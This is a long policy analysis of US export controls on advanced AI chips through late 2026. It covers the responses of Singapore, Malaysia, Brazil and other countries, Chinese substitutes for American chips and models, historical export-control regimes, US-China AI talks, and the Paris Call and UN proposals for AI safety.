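In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), a minister told Singapore's parliament that the country had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. But he expected companies in Singapore to take such controls into account where they applied, and said Singapore did not condone using the country to evade them. Singapore's customs service would help American investigators as far as local law allowed. The government also planned to support local companies that wanted approval as validated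 end users under the diffusion rule.

In April 2025 Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025) drew traders' attention to foreign controls on advanced chips. Later that month, Singapore's deputy prime minister brought up the country's access to chips with the US Commerce Secretary (Chen, *Singapore seeks assurances on AI chip access in US talks*). Singapore thus kept its legal independence but encouraged companies to act as if the American rules applied, which gave Washington much of what it wanted without a new Singaporean law.

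### Malaysia's own permit rule

Malaysia went further and changed its own rules on 14 July 2025 to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reports that the rule took effect immediately. Anyone who knows or has reason to suspect that a chip will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

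The chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, so the government used a "catch-all" power over unlisted items. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, this power covers goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The law firm links the directive to concern that traders were using Malaysia to evade American controls.

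The permit rule covers only chips that leave or pass through Malaysia. A data center in Johor could keep its chips and rent all of them to a Chinese company without a Malaysian permit.

Malaysia reported the rule to the WTO in July 2026. According to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), Malaysia justified the rule partly under Article XXI, the same security exception that the United States would use. A government that relies on this exception for its own chip controls is in a weaker position to argue that the United States cannot use it.

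#### A promise to follow American controls

On 26 October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that appears to give up far more. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", through its own regulatory process, and to ensure that its companies do not undermine them. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it applies its export controls. The agreement could enter into force only after each government had completed its legal procedures and notified the other.

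Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry describes the promise more modestly. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), the ministry says that Article 5.2 merely provides for cooperation on sensitive goods and that Malaysian law still governs how it is carried out. This fairly describes the article's reference to domestic procedures but omits the duty to align with "all" American controls. The article does not specify whether "all" covers only the controls of October 2025 or also any that Washington adopts later. If it covers later controls, Malaysia would have to support the November 2026 rule, which Malaysian companies have good reason to oppose.

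The ministry said it signed because, without the agreement, it expected American tariffs of 24% or more on Malaysian goods instead of 19%, and a greater risk of unilateral measures. The United States was Malaysia's largest export market, buying goods worth 199 billion ringgit in 2024. This fits Gruber's account of countries joining an agreement because they can no longer keep their earlier position. The pressure came from tariffs, so it would have worked even if Malaysia had not needed American chips.

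Aligning with the United States also guarantees a country little. Thirteen months after the bargain, BIS put Malaysia on its list of countries with a higher risk of diversion.

### The five countries named in November 2026

None of the five governments publicly told its companies to disobey the new rule in the weeks after its announcement on 16 November. Two days after the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data center operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He said his ministry would ask Washington how the licences worked and pass the answers to all 117 approved projects. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centers had illegally re-exported chips. Even so, a deputy minister told parliament the next day that Malaysia would review chip shipments with help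 from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. Data center and cloud investment there reached 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Chinese demand accounts for part of the boom. An early 2025 forecast in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* was that ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, about 18% of the country's projected capacity. Operators could lose those customers if they obey the rule, or their access to chips if they defy it.

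On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere investing there and making chips for their own markets. The condition he described was that American companies' chips made in Malaysia could go only to the United States. He was not refusing the November rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and for some rentals there, and he did not tell Malaysian data centers to ignore either requirement.

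Singapore returned to its approach of early 2025. In a joint statement quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two ministries said they were studying the measure and discussing its scope with American officials. They promised action against anyone who broke Singapore's laws. Garekar reports that they were also exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, which suggests they wanted treatment closer to what American cloud companies receive.

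Thailand and Indonesia responded cautiously. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that a Thai vice minister said her government was prepared for the rule, did not want Thailand to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its likely effects. It had already helped American investigators by raiding Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, where officials found server racks without chips.

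Brazil had less warning, since public reports of smuggling had focused on Asia. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule gives no reason for listing Brazil, and suggests that the reason may be a project in the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data center. The federal government began to assess the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026) says the licence requirement may affect a supercomputer that the government plans to buy and private data centers that it encourages through a programme called Redata.

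These are first reactions, and the governments have reasons to avoid a confrontation while BIS is still taking comments and deciding its first licences. If BIS refuses many applications, the governments will lose more by complying and have more reason to look for alternatives.

### Do strict terms push buyers toward Chinese technology?

Barath Harithas of CSIS made the most detailed argument that other governments could find alternatives to American chips. In early 2025, he wrote that he expected Tier 2 countries to use their allocations under the diffusion rule at first, while wealthier ones began to invest in alternatives. These did not have to match Nvidia's best chips. Several countries might together develop simpler processors for particular industrial tasks, perhaps using RISC-V, a chip architecture that anyone may build on. Developers could also use open-weight models, which were exempt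 from the rule's control on model weights.

He thought American control would hold as long as switching cost more than complying, other chips remained too inefficient, and China's technology developed more slowly than Washington expected. He also saw strong reasons for buyers to stay with Nvidia, because leaving means rebuilding software, moving data and retraining staff.

The diffusion rule provides no test of this prediction because BIS never enforced it. Harithas had thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule. The better test is whether substitutes now exist for a country that wants them, and the answer differs between chips and models.

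#### Chips

Huawei is the leading Chinese supplier. The table applies the TPP formula to published speeds. The figure for the 910C comes from a 2025 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the figures for the later Huawei chips come from the roadmap Huawei announced in September 2025.

| Chip | Release | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,830 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
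| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,500 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026, as planned | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Late 2027, as planned | 16,000 | 1.0 |

By its own plan, Huawei would match the H100 about five years after Nvidia released it. The Ascend 950 scores lower than its predecessor on this measure, though Huawei designed it to handle smaller number formats and move data faster, which helps in running models.

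Buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis found that a Huawei system of 384 chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but used roughly four times as much electricity. A government with cheap power and a modest need for computing may accept the higher electricity use.

The supply of Chinese chips has been a bigger obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. CSIS had cited a projection of 1.8 million by the end of the year. Kessler had an interest in giving a low number, since it suggested that the controls were working. But judging by smuggling estimates, even 1.8 million chips would not have met Chinese demand. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 came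 from smuggled chips. If so, Chinese companies were taking large risks to get chips that Huawei could not supply or match, and Huawei would have few to spare for countries such as Malaysia or Brazil.

Some foreign governments have shown signs of interest in Chinese chips. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Brazil has since gone further. Its state data-processing company, Serpro, has finished testing Huawei equipment and is negotiating to install it in the federal government's infrastructure, according to *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (Machado da Costa, 2026).

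That report appeared on 3 December, 17 days after BIS announced the American rule. Such tests usually take longer, so Serpro had probably begun testing before Brazil was on the list. The rule may have strengthened the case for a purchase already under discussion. Serpro also faces a legal risk, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls. If Washington enforced that view, buyers would have to give up more American technology to escape American rules.

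#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are a much better substitute. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that in early December the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Anyone can download such a model and keep using it even if the US government or the developer later objects.

The gap is wider in some fields. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government evaluation of an earlier version, Kimi K3, in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A government that wants a model to find weaknesses in its power grid would probably notice a difference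 of this size, though a bank that wants help with customer letters may not.

Open weights do not remove the need for chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, an operator using H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory, needs:

2,800 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 35 chips

That means at least five servers, or about $1.5 million at the price used above, and many more to serve a large number of users. A Malaysian-owned company would need an American licence to buy even those five, so it would still depend on American chips even if it avoided the American model.

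Harithas was therefore largely right that open models would give countries a way to avoid American terms, but the evidence does not show that those terms drove countries to adopt them. Open models also appeal to users because they are cheap, private and easy to adapt. Companies gained another reason to want them in June 2026, when foreign users suddenly lost access to Anthropic's models for reasons unrelated to chips. Harithas's conditions for continued American control of computing power still mostly hold. If China produces enough competitive chips for export, they will stop holding, and strict American terms will then give buyers a reason to switch.

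### China's rules for foreign products

China can refuse American rules more effectively than most countries because it controls supplies that others need. It produces most of the world's refined rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Shortages soon stopped production at some foreign car factories. In the negotiations that followed, China agreed to approve more shipments, and Washington lifted restrictions on the sale of chip design software to Chinese companies.

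On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced controls structured much like the American ones. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain products to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. The usual American threshold for controlled content is 25%. A German company exporting a €10,000 magnet assembly to a third country would need China's permission if the assembly contained €10 of Chinese rare earths. A second test covered products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, whatever they contained, much as the foreign direct product rule does for American technology.

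The ministry said it would review applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI with potential military uses. ASML's lithography machines could then have needed permission from both the United States, because of their light source, and China, because of their magnets.

China was due to start applying its main rules for foreign-made products on 1 December 2025, but suspended them for a year after Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of October. The United States suspended for the same period a new rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China had made Washington suspend a control by threatening one of its own, and Malaysia and Singapore have no comparable way to do that.

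On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

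The draft resembles the diffusion rule's control on model weights, which also did not cover published models or online access. It is narrower than the rare-earth rule because it covers technology leaving China but not goods that foreigners make from that technology. But it matters to any country that hopes to replace American AI with Chinese AI. A bank in Jakarta can keep a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but if the developer stops publishing its best models, the bank may need Beijing's approval to install the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski find that relying on open-weight models carries more political risk than people usually assume.

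## Do unilateral chip controls help or hinder international agreements on AI?

The United States can put a chip rule into force the day it publishes it, while an international agreement takes years and may never come. Acting alone sometimes leads other countries to follow, as when Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment. But those two countries had products that Washington needed them to restrict, and most countries do not. Chip controls have not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI safety, but the talks have produced no known limits on AI development, and China is not the only party reluctant to accept such limits.

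### CoCom and Wassenaar

For most of the Cold War, Western governments decided together which technology to keep from the communist countries. They met in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950. It eventually had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Without a treaty, members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and enforced them through their own laws. A member needed the agreement of all the others to sell one of the more sensitive items to a communist country, so any other member could block an American sale.

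CoCom also rested partly on pressure. Under a 1951 law, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, at a time when Western Europe needed the money. The United States also kept stricter controls of its own, and the pipeline dispute of 1982 began when it tried to impose some of them on allies that had not agreed to them. Membership did not guarantee compliance either. Japan belonged to CoCom, but in the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers.

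CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement took its place in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members keep shared lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but none can veto another's sale. Each government decides which licences to grant and tells the others about some of its refusals.

Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists takes consensus, so one member can hold up a new control. Each government then has to change its own law. In 2013 the members agreed to control certain hacking software, but security researchers objected that the wording also covered tools they used to find and fix security flaws. The members revised it in 2017, and the American version did not take effect until 2022. Agreement has become harder since Russia invaded Ukraine that year, because Russia can block controls that would hurt its armed forces.

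The United States restricted AI chips without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement to act. A Wassenaar listing would have needed Russia's agreement, and even then it would not have obliged any member to refuse a sale to China. Some members have since worked around the need for consensus. In September 2024 BIS introduced controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This lets willing governments build a common list without a vote, but any of them can stop following it.

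### How Japan and the Netherlands joined

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment and AI chips to China. American toolmakers lost Chinese sales at once, while ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still sell many of their machines there. Unless the Dutch and Japanese governments also restricted exports, the controls would have cost American companies business without doing much to slow Chinese chipmakers.

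The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on some of ASML's more advanced lithography machines followed in September. Neither set of rules named China as its target.

Chinese buyers used the time in between to stockpile machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, although ASML was partly filling older orders. If the three countries had announced their controls together, buyers might have had less time to stockpile. But the United States would have had to delay its own controls during the negotiations, and news of the talks could have set off the same rush.

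In October 2023 BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some older ASML machines, but its waiver for countries with matching controls has covered the Netherlands since September 2024. Dutch officials now decide those licences under Dutch law. The Netherlands therefore gained control over individual licensing decisions by adopting much of the policy the United States wanted.

The Dutch case is the best evidence that acting alone can lead to cooperation, but it is hard to repeat with AI chips. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, so the United States needed Dutch help and had a reason to bargain for it. The United States also needs Malaysia's help to catch smugglers, but Malaysia has no comparable product to withhold.

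### What acting first can contribute

The clearest advantage of unilateral controls is speed. BIS announced the November 2026 rule on a Monday and put it into force that Thursday. Chips last for years, so the chips companies buy during a long negotiation will still be running when an agreement is reached. If the next few generations of AI models are as dangerous as BIS feared in January 2025, an imperfect control now may be more useful than a better one in ten years.

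Controls also give other governments a reason to cooperate, because they can offer cooperation in return for easier access to chips. The EU and Malaysia have both promised to bring some of their rules closer to American ones. But neither obtained a limit on what American companies may build, and a general agreement on AI safety would have to bind the United States too.

A third possible contribution is monitoring. An agreement to limit the largest training runs would need a way to find large clusters of chips. Export licensing already produces records of buyers and quantities, and the chip location checks that Congress is considering could add to them. Total processing performance (TPP) would also give negotiators a ready-made unit for comparing different chips.

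The records have large gaps, however. Suppose governments agreed to forbid secret training runs of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the diffusion rule. At 40% of their peak speed, the number of H100s that could finish such a run in a year (31.5 million seconds) is:

10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31.5 million) ≈ 8,000

The low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by more than 160 clusters of that size. American records also don't cover the chips that Chinese companies make domestically. The records could therefore help verify an agreement among Nvidia's customers in third countries, but verifying China's compliance would require inspections that China had accepted.

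Other governments would also have to trust the monitoring system. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) warns that American inspections could turn data centers in Europe and South-East Asia into something like US enclaves. A Chinese university has reason to put this strongly, but governments that are not friendly to China could also object. An international body could run the same checks and raise less suspicion, if the United States were willing to hand them over.

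### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear export controls are a test of whether other suppliers follow when one acts first. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published common guidelines in 1978. The countries became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and makes decisions by consensus.

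The guidelines required international inspection of the nuclear items that a member sold, but not of the buyer's other nuclear items. A 1978 US law went further by making American nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons depend on "full-scope safeguards", meaning inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The American rule took 14 years to become the common one. In the meantime, when the new law stopped American fuel shipments to India's Tarapur power station, France took over the supply. The group adopted full-scope safeguards as a general condition only in 1992, prompted by inspectors' discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

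The nuclear precedent is weaker for AI because the nuclear suppliers had a treaty to build on. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most buyers had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. The IAEA already had inspectors. No treaty on advanced AI sets out what buyers have given up or what they should get in return.

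Another difference is that the Soviet Union helped to write the nuclear guidelines. The superpowers were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. China is the main target of the chip controls, so it has less reason to help enforce them. A closer equivalent would be for the United States and China both to restrict exports to companies that refused safety inspections. China's own proposed controls on AI technology could eventually become part of such an arrangement, but so far the two countries have used export controls mainly against each other.

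Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate for AI chips than for nuclear material. Few civilian projects need weapons-grade uranium, but a hospital, a bank and a weapons laboratory can all use the same AI chip. Refusing a country chips therefore harms its ordinary business much more than refusing it weapons-grade uranium, and makes it less likely to accept the refusal as a safety measure.

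### Why other governments may not follow

CoCom gave its members a veto, but foreign governments can only comment on the November rule, and BIS decides what to do with their comments. Even a government that agrees with the rule's aims would have to defend at home a policy it had no part in writing and could not amend.

It would also have to worry that the next American administration might change the policy. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, a country that had passed a law to match it would have been left with the costs of that law and without the promised access to chips. Treaties can end too, and the United States has left several, but withdrawal usually requires notice, and members can at least object to a change in terms.

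The mixture of safety and commercial aims may be a greater obstacle to agreement. According to press reports described by Fudan University, the draft rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would have set the lightest conditions for companies buying fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required larger buyers to get prior approval. For projects of more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to make a "matching investment" in the American AI industry.

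Security assurances make sense if the danger is theft or misuse, but an investment in the United States does not make a data center in another country safer. Saif Khan, who worked on national security in the Biden administration, said the draft's scope raised concerns that Washington would use the controls as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". A White House official said the draft did not reflect Trump's position, but a foreign government that had read those reports could still reasonably worry that Washington would make further demands.

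Three days after news of the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department invited American companies to form consortia and propose complete packages of chips, models and software for export. The department promotes American AI abroad while deciding which foreign companies may buy the chips to compete with it. The exemption for American companies in the five countries named in November adds to the impression that the controls serve American commercial interests. Other countries would be easier to persuade to join a safety agreement if someone without a commercial interest applied its terms.

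### Chips in the talks between Trump and Xi

The Commerce Department issued the November rule as Trump was leaving for Asia, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. The department said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries, according to a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

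China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", and said it ran counter to understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked it to return to consultation. Both ministries complained that the United States was interfering in China's trade with other countries, which is also the main complaint a third country might make.

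Xi and Trump met on 19 November as planned. In the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention chips.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account a day later, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, because Trump had taken a "very firm line". It is unclear from his remarks whether Trump took that line with Xi in Shenzhen. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work, according to *Trump and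 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The Shenzhen meeting was the leaders' third of the year. They had agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, and in September to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States was restricting AI chip exports throughout this period.

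China has kept talking about AI despite the chip controls, so the controls do not make talks impossible. In July 2024, by contrast, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Its willingness to keep talking about AI suggests that it values the subject, or at least the channel of communication. But talking commits China to little. Accepting limits on its own AI development would be a bigger step, and the controls give it several reasons to refuse.

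Capping computing power at present levels would preserve an American lead that the controls helped create. Inspections would be more awkward because, if China relies on smuggled chips as much as Epoch AI estimates, honestly declaring its clusters would reveal many of those chips and could expose their suppliers to American prosecution. An agreement that relied on such declarations would probably have to include some form of amnesty.

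In principle, Washington could offer to relax its controls in exchange for verified limits on AI. It has already relaxed some for other reasons. Fudan University's list of the conditions on H200 sales to China includes outside testing, a sales cap and a ban on military use, but no limits on the AI models that buyers may train. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as the country tried to develop its own chips. Beijing may want better chips than the H200, or it may no longer want to depend on American chips. If it no longer wants to depend on them, the offer will lose value the longer Washington waits.

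Chip controls also make other bargains harder. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip export controls (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. If they trade chip restrictions for tariff cuts or soybean purchases, they cannot later trade the same restrictions for safety limits.

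The United States is reluctant too. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chip controls can be a step toward an agreement only if the government that runs them wants one. Xi's calls for cooperation do not prove that China would accept strict limits, but Trump's position means that Beijing has not had to work out what it would give up by accepting them.

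### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Other governments have begun to address risks that chip controls don't cover. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

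The signatories promise to develop common methods for evaluating advanced models and to publish findings that are not sensitive. Developers agree to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to decline. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also want to share warnings about serious incidents, but agree only to explore whether they need a new mechanism for this.

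Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global AI framework with independent oversight within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

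| | November 2026 chip rule | Paris Call | Guterres's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Companies that supply, own or rent out advanced AI chips | The governments and companies that signed | UN member states, if they agree |
| Testing of models | None | Common methods; outside testing where appropriate | A testing regime |
| Incidents | No duty to report AI accidents | Shared warnings about serious incidents | Openness about incidents and near misses |
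| Ability to shut down models | Not required | Promised by developers | Not specified |
| Penalty for non-compliance | Fines, prosecution or loss of supply | None specified | Still to be negotiated |

Suppose a French company trains a model that turns out to help people attack power grids. The November rule does not require the company to look for that ability or tell anyone about it. Under the Paris Call, a signatory should disclose the risk and be able to switch the model off on its own servers. But if it refuses, the declaration would not stop it from buying more chips. An agreement could combine the two approaches by making access to chips depend on testing, as nuclear exports depend on inspections. Neither the Paris Call nor the reported outline of Guterres's proposal does this.

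The Barbados summit also discussed the shortage of computing power in poorer countries. Participants proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power, and Prime Minister Mia Mottley, the host, said countries should be able to build, test and use AI on their own terms. American export rules would affect where those pools could go. A Caribbean pool in Barbados would not ordinarily need an American licence, but a South American pool in Brazil would need one from the first chip unless the recipient had an American parent company.
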